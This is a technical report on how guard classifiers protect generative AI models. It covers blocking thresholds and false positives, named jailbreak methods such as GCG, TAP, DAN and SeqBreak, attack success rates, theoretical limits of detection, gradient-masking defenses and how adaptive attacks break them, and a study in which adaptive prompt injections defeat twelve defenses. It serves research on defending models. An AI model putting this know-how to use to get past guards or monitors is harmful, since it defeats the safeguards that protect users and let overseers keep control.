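# Robustness requirements of generative models and of the classifiers that guard them

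## Generators, guard classifiers and attacks on them

A generative model, or generator, produces the text, code, image or action that a user asks for. Companies that sell access to the strongest generators usually run a second model beside them, called a guard classifier or guard. It reads the user's input, the generator's output or both, and decides whether to allow or block what it reads. The guard is separate from the generator, so the same generator can be offered with different guards. When Anthropic launched the language model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it also offered the same underlying model to a small group of security organizations as Claude Mythos 5, with the guards lifted in some areas.

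People who want forbidden help have to get past both the generator and the guard classifier. The generator needs most of what the input contains to write a good answer. The guard only has to choose between two verdicts, so it might be able to work from a blurred, masked or reworded copy. Whether that difference favors defenders or attackers is an open question in AI security.

### How a request passes through a guarded system

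Suppose a user asks for help with a failing experiment on a respiratory virus. The user may work in a vaccine laboratory or may intend harm, and the request may read the same in both cases.

The first check is on the input, and Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* describes it from the user's side. Classifiers run on every request and cover everything the model reads, including the latest message, saved memory, web search results, files and connected services. Text that somebody else wrote can therefore trigger a block. If the input guard flags the virus question, the system runs it again on a weaker model, Claude Opus 5, and tells the user about the switch. Other flagged requests get no answer. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* gives the example of attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning.

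A request that passes the input guard reaches the generator, which may still refuse it because developers train generators to refuse certain requests. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI trains the model's biology refusals separately from its classifiers so that the two defenses are less likely to fail on the same input.

In higher-risk uses of GPT-6 Astra, classifiers monitor the generator's activations, the internal numbers it computes, while it writes. When the activations suggest harmful content, the system stops streaming text to the user, runs a separate check, and then either resumes or ends the answer. OpenAI also scans conversations in two tiers. A fast classifier picks out those that touch on biology or cybersecurity, and a slower reasoning model then blocks responses that fall into a high-risk category.

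Checking both the prompt and the generated text catches more than checking either alone, though sometimes not by much. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that, on a deliberately hard test set, the monitor caught 87.7% of high-risk biology cases at the prompt, 89.7% at the generated text and 94.8% overall. For cybersecurity, the figures were 74.9%, 79.8% and 80.6%. Two checks with independent errors would have caught about 95% of the cybersecurity cases, so the two checks seem to have missed mostly the same conversations.

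*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) places these defenses in a pipeline of six stages: training, input guard, input modification, inference, output refinement and output guard. Input modification changes the prompt before the generator processes it, for example by adding a safety instruction.

### Kinds of guard in use

The survey *SoK* (2025) classifies guards by when they act (before the generator reads the prompt, during its computation or after it produces an output) and by how they work (with fixed rules, a statistical model or a second language model). It also classifies them by how finely they analyze content and by whether they can protect a closed model that outsiders reach only through an interface.

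Guards built on language models now dominate, according to *Opir* (2026). Meta's Llama Guard set the pattern for them. Meta built it by further training Llama 2 7B, a general-purpose model, on a safety dataset with six categories of harm. Llama Guard reads a written policy along with the content and returns "safe" or "unsafe". To change the categories, an operator has to rewrite the policy prompt or retrain the model.

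Some newer guards reason about the policy before they answer. OpenAI's *Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* describes one such model and reports that a conventional classifier trained on tens of thousands of labeled examples can still be more accurate, and that the reasoning takes time and computing power. This is a good reason to put a fast classifier in front of a slower reasoning model.

*guardscope* (2026) lists several further types of guard for agents, models that carry out actions as well as write text. LlamaFirewall combines a jailbreak detector, a check of the agent's behavior against its stated goal and a scan of the code it writes. GuardAgent turns a safety request into program code that checks the agent's actions. ShieldAgent extracts rules from policy documents and tests sequences of actions against them.

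### Thresholds and the two kinds of error

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) formally defines generators, policies and guards. A generator G(u, r) returns an output for a prompt u and a random seed r. A policy is a set B of forbidden outputs. A guard is a computable function F(u, w) that returns 1 to block the output w on prompt u, or 0 to pass it. The guard is *sound* if it blocks every forbidden output of the generator, *permissive* if it passes every permitted one, and *exact* if it does both. A guard can trivially be sound by blocking everything or permissive by passing everything.

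Guards make two kinds of error. A false positive is a harmless item that the guard flags, and a false negative is a harmful item that it misses. Many guards score how likely the content is to be harmful and block it when the score reaches a set value, called the decision threshold. The table shows invented scores for eight requests and the verdicts at three thresholds.

| Request | True class | Score | Threshold 0.3 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.8 |
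|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explain a blood test result | Harmless | 0.05 | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| History of smallpox eradication | Harmless | 0.15 | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| How vaccine makers weaken a virus | Harmless | 0.35 | Block (false positive) | Allow | Allow |
| Safety rules for a virus laboratory | Harmless | 0.40 | Block (false positive) | Allow | Allow |
| Homework on how a toxin acts | Harmless | 0.60 | Block (false positive) | Block (false positive) | Allow |
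| Weapon question disguised as fiction | Harmful | 0.45 | Block | Allow (false negative) | Allow (false negative) |
| Weapon question in laboratory jargon | Harmful | 0.70 | Block | Block | Allow (false negative) |
| Weapon question asked plainly | Harmful | 0.95 | Block | Block | Block |

At a threshold of 0.3, the guard stops all three harmful weapon questions but also three of the five harmless requests, a false positive rate of 60%. At 0.8, it flags no harmless requests but misses two of the three harmful ones. No threshold classifies all eight correctly, because the harmful question disguised as fiction scores lower than the harmless homework request. Raising the threshold trades false positives for missed harmful requests, so to reduce both, the developer needs a guard that scores the two groups further apart.

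Tests of deployed systems show the same trade-off. SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, sent harmful and benign biology requests to OpenAI's models with their safeguards on. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66.2% of the requests that SecureBio had marked for refusal and allowed 99% of the benign ones. GPT-6 Astra refused 82.9% and allowed 95.3%, so it had fewer false negatives and more false positives. The generator and its guards had both changed between the two tests, so the difference reflects more than a moved threshold.

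A developer decides how strict a guard classifier should be by judging whether blocking harmless queries or missing harmful ones does more harm. For Fable 5's launch, Anthropic chose to block almost all biology queries. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company expected many false positives and accepted them because misuse in biology could be catastrophic.

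### Adversarial examples and jailbreaks

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. With images, the attacker starts from a picture x that the classifier f labels correctly and looks for a change δ such that f(x + δ) differs from f(x), while no color value changes by more than a small limit ε. Researchers often set ε at 8 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255, which a viewer hardly notices. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 color values, and the attacker shifts each one in whichever direction lowers the score of the correct label. Each shift has very little effect on the score, but the effects can add up enough to change the label.

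Changes to text are visible, unlike small changes to an image. Attacks on language models usually take the form of jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to give help its developer has forbidden. Some are found by a numerical search much like the one for images. GCG uses a model's gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes in the input, to find a string of characters that makes the model start its reply by agreeing to the request. CodeAttack presents the forbidden request as code to complete. In TAP, one language model writes prompts, another scores them, and the search continues from the higher-scoring prompts.

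Jailbreaks quickly become outdated. Luo and Han tried 19 attacks on six unguarded models. A well-known prompt that tells the model to play a persona called DAN worked for 95% of forbidden goals on Vicuna, an early open model, but for none on GPT-4o. SeqBreak, a template that disguises the request, still worked for 98% of goals on GPT-4o and 60% on Claude Sonnet 4. Both models are now well behind current ones.

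An attacker on a guarded system usually needs one input that gets past both the guard and the generator's refusal training. If the input gets past only the guard, the generator may still refuse the request. An input that gets past only the refusal training makes the generator write the forbidden text, but an output guard can still block it.

OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol show how much the second requirement can matter. Automated searches found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across many forbidden requests without being redesigned for each. With blocking off, the jailbroken model succeeded on 83.0% of the tasks in CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark. With blocking on, the rate was 10.0%. It fell to 0% after OpenAI added further defenses, but that result covers only this one known attack. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tested the same safeguards with extra access, found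 universal cybersecurity jailbreaks in every round of testing, often within hours.

Prompts made to fool a generator sometimes get past guards unchanged. *Less Diverse, Less Safe* (2025) generated attack prompts against language models that produce several candidate answers and select among them, then tested the prompts on four guards: Llama Guard 3, Llama Guard 4 and two of OpenAI's moderation services. Prompts developed on Llama 3.1 8B got past the guards about 82% of the time on average. These guards are general-purpose content filters, so the figure does not carry over directly to the specialized guards around the newest models. But the result shows that a defender cannot count on a guard and a generator failing on different inputs.

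### Access and attack success rate

The difficulty of an attack depends on what the attacker can see. A white-box attacker has the model's internals, including its weights and gradients, while a black-box attacker can only send queries and read the replies. A black-box attacker can still run a white-box search on an open model and try the resulting prompts on the closed one. In Luo and Han's tests, GCG prompts transferred this way worked for 99% of goals on GPT-3.5 and 2% on Claude Sonnet 4.

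Grey-box access lies between white-box and black-box access. OpenAI gave outside testers of GPT-6 Astra an interface that reported blocking decisions at different stages of the safeguards, which ordinary users never see. Testers who know a defense this well can design an attack specifically for it, called an adaptive attack.

Attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attacker gets the forbidden result through the whole system. Published figures often depart from this definition, and Luo and Han show how far the variants can diverge. Some researchers average over all attempts, while others count a goal as achieved if any of N attempts succeeds. If a single attempt works 2% of the time and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 80 tries is 1 − 0.98^80, or about 80%, so both 2% and 80% would accurately describe the same attack. When Luo and Han tested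 undisguised forbidden requests against Vicuna, the requests succeeded for 58% of goals with 5 queries per goal, 83% with 15, and 98% with 80.

The number also depends on the judge and the target. The judge, now usually another language model, decides whether each reply counts as a success, and such judges count some failed attacks as successes and miss some successful ones. Luo and Han's figures for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 are for generators without added guards, whereas OpenAI's 10.0% is for an attack on the full system.

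### What robustness means for each component

A robust guard classifies inputs correctly, even when an attacker rewords, pads or perturbs them. Stability alone is not enough, because a guard that blocks everything is stable but misclassifies every harmless input.

*Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) tries to prove this kind of robustness mathematically. Listing every harmful sentence is impossible, so the method works on the guard's internal representation, the list of numbers it computes from a text. It draws boxes around regions that represent harmful content and checks whether the guard flags every point inside them. The guard's last step is a sigmoid function, which turns a raw score into a probability. Because this function never decreases, a lower bound on the raw scores in a box also gives a lower bound on the probabilities. All the classifiers tested, built on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B,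 had regions where harmful content could pass. A point in such a region may not match any sentence a person could type, so finding one shows that the guarantee fails but does not by itself provide a working attack.

A robust generator refuses harmful requests under attack and still answers harmless ones well. In OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On high-risk biology jailbreaks, the system card shows a rise from 5.8% to 97.3%. The comparison somewhat favors the newer model because the attackers that wrote the prompts were instructed to beat earlier GPT models, though half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training. The share of benign biology requests that the model did not needlessly refuse fell from 98.9% to 97.8%.

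A generator can comply with a harmless request and still answer it poorly, so avoiding refusal is not enough. Luo and Han therefore score each defended generator on ordinary instructions by having a judge model compare its answers with those of a reference model. Without such a test, a defense that garbles every prompt could look successful because attackers would get nothing useful, even though other users wouldn't either.

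## The argument that a guard can afford to lose information

A transformation is any change to an input before a model reads it, such as added noise, masked words or a rewording. The argument for transforming what a guard classifier reads has five premises:

1. A guard's answer is one bit, allow or block, while a generator's answer may be thousands of words long.
2. Some transformations leave the evidence of harm readable.
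3. Those transformations destroy the changes that an attacker makes to fool the guard.
4. The guard can read a transformed copy while the generator reads the original.
5. The attacker cannot cheaply adapt to the transformation.

If all five are true, a developer can make the guard more robust than the generator.

Giving the two models separate copies of the input is easy when the guard is a separate program. It does not work for classifiers that monitor a generator's activations, because the generator computes those from the original input. Experiments are needed to show whether attackers can adapt, and many published defenses have failed against attackers who did.

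A short answer can require a lot of information. Whether a bank card number passes its checksum is a yes-or-no question, but answering it requires every digit. Having few possible answers does help in one respect. In *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) studied images that a smooth generative model produces from a list of random numbers. They calculated the minimum share of these images that must lie close to an image of another class, whatever the classifier, and found that it grows with the number of classes.

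Even when a guard has only two classes, many blocked images are a small change away from ones it allows, which helps an attacker. Let L be the most that an image can change per unit of change in the random numbers that generate it. L is a small distance when there are many random numbers. By the paper's formula, if a guard blocks half of all images, at least 68% of the blocked ones lie within L of an allowed image. If it blocks only 1%, at least 96% do, because a small region has few points far from its edge. Having only two classes therefore protects a guard less when it blocks few images.

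### Three quantities to measure

Take a guard F, a generator G and a transformation T, and write F∘T for the guard reading a transformed input. Three quantities show whether T helps:

- **The guard's added error** is err(F∘T) − err(F), where err is the share of ordinary inputs, with no attack, that the guard misclassifies. The developer may retrain the guard on transformed inputs first.
- **The generator's lost quality** is q(G) − q(G∘T), where q scores the answers to ordinary requests.
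- **The fall in attack success** is ASR(F) − ASR(F∘T), where ASR is the attack success rate. The generator reads the original both times, and the attacker knows about T.

The argument holds only if T adds little error to the guard's classifications, makes attacks much less successful, and would greatly reduce the quality of the generator's output if applied to its input. Users don't experience this loss of quality, because the generator never reads the transformed copy. The third condition matters because if T barely hurt the generator, the developer could transform the input for both models, and the guard would have no special advantage.

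### Masking half of a coding request

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker sends a 400-word request for ransomware. Twelve of the words point to this purpose, and the guard blocks any request in which it detects at least four such words. Another 30 words give details that the program has to get right, such as file types. The request ends with 20 nonsense words that make the guard answer "allow", but only if none of them is missing. T masks each word with probability one half.

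| What survives the masking | Probability |
|---|---|
| At least 4 of the 12 telling words | 93% |
| All 30 details | About 1 in a billion |
| The complete attack string | About 1 in a million |

Reading a masked copy adds about 7 percentage points to the guard's error on requests like this, but it cuts attack success against the guard from 100% to about 7%. A generator reading the same copy would lose about 15 of the 30 details and write a useless program.

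The argument depends on a harmful request showing its harm in many places. An attacker who knows about the masking can drop the attack string and reword the request until only four words reveal the harm. A guard that reads the full text would still block this request, but the masked copy keeps all four words only 6% of the time. Running both guards does not solve the problem, because a request with four such words and the attack string usually gets past both.

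### When one word decides

Suppose that one request is for a program to encrypt files "with the owners' knowledge" and another is identical but has "without" in place of "with". When the mask covers that word, the two requests become the same text, so any verdict is wrong for one of them. If both requests are equally common, a guard that sees the word half the time and otherwise guesses will be wrong at least 25% of the time. A larger model or more training cannot lower that figure. If the guard read several independently masked copies, some would reveal the word, but the guard would have to give those copies enough weight.

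Dehghan Tarzjani, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost*, built 57 pairs of this kind for models that process a picture and text together. In one example, the picture shows a railing at a cliff edge, and it is safe to stand "behind" the railing but not "beyond" it. The dangers here are accidents rather than misuse, but a classifier faces the same difficulty.

The researchers also altered the pictures. The model Qwen2.5-VL-32B judged 43 of the 57 pairs correctly with the original picture, 42 when a caption replaced it and 17 when a plain gray image did. A caption discards nearly everything in a picture, but it can keep the fact that matters. However, in a separate set of pairs, where the pictures differed instead of the words, adding noise to the models' internal representation of a dangerous picture changed the verdict to "safe" in 28 of 66 cases that the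 models had judged correctly. The region that made those pictures dangerous covered a median of 2.65% of the image. Whether evidence of harm stays readable therefore depends on the transformation and the harm.

A guard that relies on alarming words should cope better with masking, because such words often appear several times, but it would also flag harmless requests that contain them. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) gives the example "how to kill a Python process?", from a test set of harmless prompts with violent vocabulary. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a guard whose training data pairs harmful texts with 155,769 harmless twins on the same topic, so that the guard cannot rely on keywords. A guard trained this way has to use finer differences between the twins, which masking may hide.

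### Transforming an input adds no evidence

Let Y be the true class of a request, harmful or harmless, and X the request itself. The mutual information I(Y; X) measures, in bits, how much reading X reduces uncertainty about Y. If T works only from X, perhaps with some random choices of its own, then

I(Y; T(X)) ≤ I(Y; X).

This is the data-processing inequality. In plain words, transforming an input never adds evidence of harm. The proof splits the information in X and T(X) together in two ways:

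I(Y; X) + I(Y; T(X) | X) = I(Y; T(X)) + I(Y; X | T(X)).

The vertical bar means "given". The second term on the left is zero, because T(X) adds no information about Y once X is known. The last term on the right is the information that T discards, and it cannot be negative. In the "with" and "without" example, the full request carries one bit about its class, and the masked copy carries half a bit on average.

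The inequality also holds when T is a large language model that rewords the request. The model's training may help it interpret the text, but it adds no facts about this particular sender. Even under attack, an ideal guard gains nothing from a transformation, because it could carry out any useful one itself. A transformation can therefore help only by correcting the errors of an imperfect classifier.

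Real classifiers make many errors that could be corrected. Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues found 78 cases in which a model judged a dangerous picture safe. In 61 of them, the same model correctly answered a direct question about the hazard, so it had the evidence but its verdict did not reflect it. The researchers strengthened the model's attention to the relevant parts of the picture and recovered 32 of 59 missed hazards. This improved the classifier without removing anything from its input, so a fair test of a transformation should compare it with improvements to the guard itself.

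### Excessive invariance

A guard that classifies a transformed copy of each input is invariant, because it gives the same verdict to all inputs whose transformed copies are identical. This invariance is useful when the inputs differ only in an attacker's noise. When they differ in their true class, the guard is excessively invariant, and an attacker can change the meaning of an input without changing the verdict.

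Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, showed how much of an image an ordinary classifier ignores. They built a network that can also run backwards and separated the numbers in its final layer that decide the class from the rest. They combined the deciding numbers from one image with the rest from another and ran the network backwards. The resulting picture looked like the second image, but the network gave it exactly the same probabilities for all 1,000 classes as it gave the first. A search on a conventional network, ResNet-152, produced nearly the same effect.

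A classifier can be highly accurate on ordinary inputs and still miss changes that alter the correct label. In another experiment by Jacobsen and colleagues, a network learned to tell points on a small sphere from points on a larger one with 100% accuracy, but they could still move points from the small sphere to the large one without changing its prediction. Low added error on ordinary requests is therefore weak support for the premise that harm stays readable, because an attacker can search for inputs where it does not.

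Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, explain why making a model ignore small changes can cause errors. Let ε*(x) be the size of the smallest change to x that changes its true class. A model that ignores only changes smaller than ε*(x) may still react to larger changes that don't affect the class. A model that ignores changes larger than ε*(x) also ignores the smallest change that does. Avoiding both errors would require a distance measure that always places inputs of the same class closer together than inputs of different classes. The paper proves that building such a measure is as hard as classifying perfectly, because the measure could be used to label any input by its nearest labeled neighbor.

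The researchers tested this on handwritten digits. Their model was mathematically guaranteed to keep its correct label on 87% of test images under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. They edited digits within that limit to make people read them as different digits. The model's labels matched the human readers' on 63% of 100 automatically edited images and 12% of 50 images edited by hand. The guarantee was sound, but it covered changes large enough to turn one digit into another. Among successful edits of up to 0.3 per pixel, an undefended model's labels matched people's on 33%, while the labels of a model trained to resist changes of that size matched on none.

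The same thing happens with text. In *Balanced Adversarial Training*, Chen, Ji and Evans (2022) trained the language model RoBERTa to judge whether one sentence follows from another, while randomly swapping words for synonyms. Synonym attacks then succeeded 10% of the time instead of 31%, but the success rate of attacks that replaced one word with its opposite, which should have changed the answer, rose from 56% to 67%. Also training the model to separate sentences that differ by an opposite lowered that rate to 33%, but synonym attacks went back up to 28%, so most of the protection against them was lost.

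The premise that transformations destroy an attacker's changes has mixed support too. Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, studied purification, in which an image generator cleans a picture before a classifier reads it. The cleaned pictures were further from the originals than the attacked ones were. With the generator's random choices held fixed, however, purification shrank groups of nearby pictures to about a quarter of their former radius, and this compression predicted the real gain in robustness. Purification mostly removed changes that make a picture look unnatural, while changes from one natural-looking picture to another largely survived. A fluent rewording of a harmful prompt may survive cleaning for the same reason.

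### Flagging an attack and classifying correctly

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) shows that a guard gains only a limited advantage from being able to flag a suspicious input without working out what it means. A detector here is a classifier that can also reject an input. It is robust on an input x at distance ε if it labels x correctly and, for every altered input within ε of x, either gives the correct label or rejects.

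From such a detector he builds a classifier that never rejects and is robust at distance ε/2. Given an altered input x̂, it works as follows:

1. Run the detector on x̂. If it returns a label, output that label.
2. If the detector rejects x̂, search for an input x′ within ε/2 of x̂ that the detector accepts, and output its label.
3. If there is no such input, output a random label.

Suppose an attacker has moved x by at most ε/2 to reach x̂. The search will find an input x′ that the detector accepts, because x itself lies within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts it. This x′ is at most ε/2 from x̂, and so at most ε from x. Within that distance the detector either labels correctly or rejects, and it did not reject x′, so the label is correct. Conversely, given a classifier robust at ε/2, one can build a detector robust at ε by rejecting every input that has a differently labeled input within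 ε/2.

The same reasoning applies to a guard with two verdicts. Suppose the guard allows every ordinary harmless input and blocks everything within ε of a harmful one. A new classifier can label an input harmless whenever the guard allows something within ε/2 of it. This classifier is correct on harmful and harmless inputs even after an attacker has moved them by up to ε/2. Blocking when in doubt thus doubles the change a guard can withstand, but it does not remove the underlying classification problem.

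Tramèr used the result to check 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the reported figures implied a classifier far better than any researchers had built. One detector reportedly handled 75% of images correctly under changes of size 2.9. This implied a classifier with 75% accuracy under changes of size 1.45, where the best known accuracy was 30%. Most of these detectors had been tested only against fixed attacks. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) had already reported that ten earlier detectors could be bypassed, some by attackers who did not know which defense was in use.

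The reduction has three limits. First, it ignores how much computation is needed. For a neural network, the search in step 2 is normally intractable, so an efficient detector could exist without a matching efficient classifier. Tramèr answers that a shortage of data, rather than of computing power, seems to hold robust classifiers back, so the 12 claims remain suspicious. Second, the proof needs a measure of distance in which a detour is never shorter than the direct route. The number of changed words is such a measure, but a paraphrase may change nearly every word and so count as distant from the original. Third, the proof compares two ways of assigning labels, so it does not show whether classifying is easier than writing a long answer.

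### Replies to the reduction

Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, object that Tramèr's measure does not penalize rejecting an altered input, however slight the change. One detector for handwritten digits scored 75.5% on that measure at a change of 0.4 per pixel, but for 99.3% of the test images it rejected some change as small as 0.02. A guard with this fault would block a harmless request because of a typing error.

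They therefore count rejection as an error for changes smaller than αε, where α is a number between 0 and 1 that the developer chooses. Their theorem then turns a classifier robust at distance (1 + α)ε/2 into a detector robust at distance ε, if the developer picks the best rejection rule. When α is 0, this is Tramèr's factor of two. At α = 0.5 the classifier has to withstand changes of up to 0.75ε, and at α = 1 it has to withstand the full ε, so the option to reject gives no advantage. Rejection therefore helps less when the developer tolerates fewer false alarms on slightly unusual inputs.

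Palumbo, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Two Heads are Better than One*, combined rejection with learning from the test inputs before labeling them. On a standard set of small photographs, their method reached 73.9% robust accuracy, compared with 66.6% for the best earlier classifier. Part of this gain comes from adjusting the model after the attacker has acted, which would be harder for a guard that answers each request immediately.

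The comparison with generation came later. *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning* (Gluch and Goldwasser, 2025) formally defines defense by detecting bad inputs and defense by mitigating them. The revised paper, *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025), allows attackers to send any input and limits everyone's computing power, so Tramèr's reduction does not apply. It proves that, when one side has quadratically more computing power than the other, every learnable classification task has either a defense or an attack that fools all the weaker defenders.

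The defense in this proof compares two classifiers and flags an input when they disagree. Since each input has only one correct label, disagreement means at least one classifier is wrong. The check does not work for generators, because two different answers can both be good. Gluch and colleagues construct a generative task, somewhat below the quadratic gap, that has neither such a defense nor such an attack. This gives the premise about short answers a more exact basis, which is that a guard's verdict is easier to cross-check than a long answer. It does not guarantee that any particular guard has a defense, and it remains open whether generative tasks behave like classification at the full quadratic gap.

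### Other reasons a guard may do better

A guard can also resist attacks for reasons unrelated to losing information, such as the size or quality of the model. Replacing a small guard with a larger one that receives a blurred image changes both the model and the input, so a test of blurring should use the same model on blurred and unblurred images. Guards often have less computing power than the generators they protect, which puts them at a disadvantage.

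The order of moves also matters. A defender who acts after the attacker has sent an input can choose new random numbers or spend more computation on that input. In the generative task that Gluch and colleagues constructed, this extra computation defeats attacks that succeed against every fixed model, and the defender discards no information. With purification, the effect of new random numbers is easily confused with the effect of compression. Liu and Wei found that the generator's random choices affected the cleaned picture about 170 times as much as differences between nearby inputs did, and that part of the apparent robustness arose because this randomness misdirected the attacks. Fixing the random choices before the attack isolates the effect of compression.

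Finally, a guard can block when it is unsure. Suppose a guard reading masked text stops 90% of attacks and flags 5% of harmless requests, while the same guard reading full text stops 80% and flags 1%. Lowering the threshold for blocking full text until the guard also flags 5% of harmless requests might let it stop 90% of attacks too. Masking would then be no better than lowering the threshold.

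## How defenses are tested against attackers who know them

A guard that reads a masked copy of each request may stop every published attack and still fail against someone who knows about the masking. Testers therefore use adaptive evaluation, in which they design the attack after the developer has finished the defense and use everything they know about how it works. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, add that testers have to adapt the attack again if the developer changes the defense, and that they should count an input as broken if any of their attacks works on it. Three attacks that each fool a guard on 30% of inputs may together fool it on 30% to 90% of inputs.

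Testing against a fixed list of old attacks overstates robustness, partly because developers often train on the same list or on similar prompts, so a guard can recognize the listed prompts without recognizing new ones. The listed attacks may also be too weak to show whether a defense works. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) ran a standard fixed attack against an agent built on the language model GPT-5 Mini, with no defense added. The attack never succeeded, so even a useless defense would have looked perfect. An adaptive search succeeded against the same undefended agent in 75% of cases.

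### Obfuscated gradients

Attacks on image classifiers usually follow the gradient in many small steps, often hundreds or thousands. Some defenses make the gradient useless, so the search fails even though adversarial examples still exist. Athalye and colleagues call this effect obfuscated gradients and describe three kinds:

- **Shattered gradients** are missing or wrong, for example because the defense rounds the color values.
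- **Stochastic gradients** change from run to run, because the defense makes random choices.
- **Vanishing or exploding gradients** are too small or too large to use, often because the defense passes the input through many rounds of computation.

Rounding shows why a missing gradient gives little protection. Suppose a defense g rounds each color value to the nearest tenth before the classifier f reads the picture. Raising a value from 0.42 to 0.43 changes nothing, so the gradient is zero and the search has no direction to follow. But the rounded picture is still close to the original. The attacker can therefore round the picture as usual and then compute the gradient as if rounding had left it unchanged:

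∇f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f(z), evaluated at z = g(x).

Each step of the attack is slightly inaccurate, but the errors matter little over many steps. This technique, called backward pass differentiable approximation, works for any part of a defense that a smooth function can approximate.

Against random choices, the attacker averages. If the defense applies a random transformation t, such as a random crop, the attacker samples several crops at every step and follows the average gradient:

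∇E[f(t(x))] = E[∇f(t(x))],

where E is the average over the defense's random choices. A change tuned to one crop often fails on the next, but a change tuned to the average can work on nearly all of them. This technique is known as expectation over transformation. One defense randomly switched off parts of the classifier, and averaging ten runs per step was enough to cut its accuracy to 0%.

When a defense causes vanishing gradients, the attacker searches only among inputs that the defense leaves unchanged, and so doesn't need to compute a gradient through the defense.

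Athalye and colleagues tried these techniques on nine defenses accepted at a leading machine learning conference in 2018. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and of those, six failed completely and one partially. One of the six transformed the input with methods that included cropping, compression and rebuilding the picture from patches of clean images. Its designers had reported over 60% accuracy under attack for the best versions, and the new attacks reduced this to 0%. Another of the six randomly resized and padded each picture. Its designers had measured 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack and dismissed averaging over many more random choices as "computationally impossible", but averaging reduced the accuracy to 0%. PixelDefend, an early image purifier, also failed.

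The paper lists warning signs that a defense is only hiding its gradients. One is that attacks that use the gradient do worse than attacks that don't. Another is that attacks that take many small steps do worse than attacks that take a single large one. Random guessing may also find adversarial examples that the gradient search missed. The last two signs are that allowing larger changes to the input does not raise the attack's success rate, and that allowing unlimited changes does not bring it to 100%.

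Attackers can use the same two techniques against a guard that reads transformed inputs, because most transformations are random, hard to differentiate or both. In the invented example of a ransomware request, the attack string failed because it worked only if none of its 20 words were masked. An attacker who averages over masks would look for a string that still works with half of its words missing, though only an experiment can show whether one exists.

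### Twelve defenses for language models

Nasr and colleagues carried out a similar study on 12 defenses for language models. Some of these target jailbreaks. Others target prompt injection, in which an outsider plants instructions in a web page, email or file that an agent will read. Every attack followed the same loop of proposing texts, scoring the system's responses, keeping the best attempts and trying again. The researchers used four families of attack:

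- gradient-based search;
- reinforcement learning, which trains a language model to write better attacks;
- evolutionary search, in which a language model rewrites the most promising attempts;
- a contest with $20,000 in prizes and more than 500 human participants.

The original papers on most of the defenses reported attack success rates near zero. Spotlighting marks the text that the model should trust, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these two, and adaptive ones more than 95% of the time. RPO, which adds an optimized safety prompt, failed against 98% of attacks. The attack success rate against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, rose from 2% with fixed attacks to 96% with adaptive ones. Two other defenses based on training, Circuit Breakers and StruQ, failed every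 time.

Two defenses depend on a secret. Data Sentinel prompts a model to repeat a hidden key while it reads the suspicious text, and flags a possible attack if the model fails. The adaptive attack bypassed it in every case. MELON runs the agent a second time with a different request and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same actions. With Llama 3.3 70B as the agent's model, the search attack succeeded 76% of the time without knowledge of how MELON worked and 95% of the time with full knowledge, so secrecy helped a little.

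The remaining four defenses are guards. Protect AI, PromptGuard and PIGuard are small classifiers trained on harmless prompts and known attacks, and Model Armor is a commercial product from Google. The table shows how often prompt injections succeeded with two of the models tested and what share of ordinary tasks the agent completed.

| Guard | Gemini 2.5 Pro: fixed attack | Adaptive attack | Tasks completed | GPT-5 Mini: fixed attack | Adaptive attack | Tasks completed |
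|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 74% | 0% | 75% | 72% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 39% | 0% | 81% | 42% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 72% | 0% | 75% | 77% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 39% | 0% | 49% | 54% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 59% | 0% | 56% | 61% |

PromptGuard left the agent useful but stopped almost no adaptive attacks. PIGuard stopped the most, but with Gemini it nearly halved the share of completed tasks. A guard that interrupts so much ordinary work will stop some attacks by accident, so PIGuard's lower attack success rate may come partly from a strict threshold. The researchers left out tasks that Protect AI made impossible, so the rise from 75% to 81% with that guard does not mean that it helped attackers.

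Many of the successful injections read like routine office notices. They contain no fragile string that a transformation could break, and rewording them would probably preserve the instruction. The guards failed because the text looked harmless out of context, and blurring or masking it would not add the missing context.

Human attackers were more reliable than the automated search. On the 29 combinations of task, model and defense that both attempted, at least one participant succeeded on each one, while the search succeeded on 69% within 800 queries. The best individual participant reached 75%. The comparison favors the humans somewhat, because many people worked on each problem and the search had one run.

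### What a guard adds to the attacker's problem

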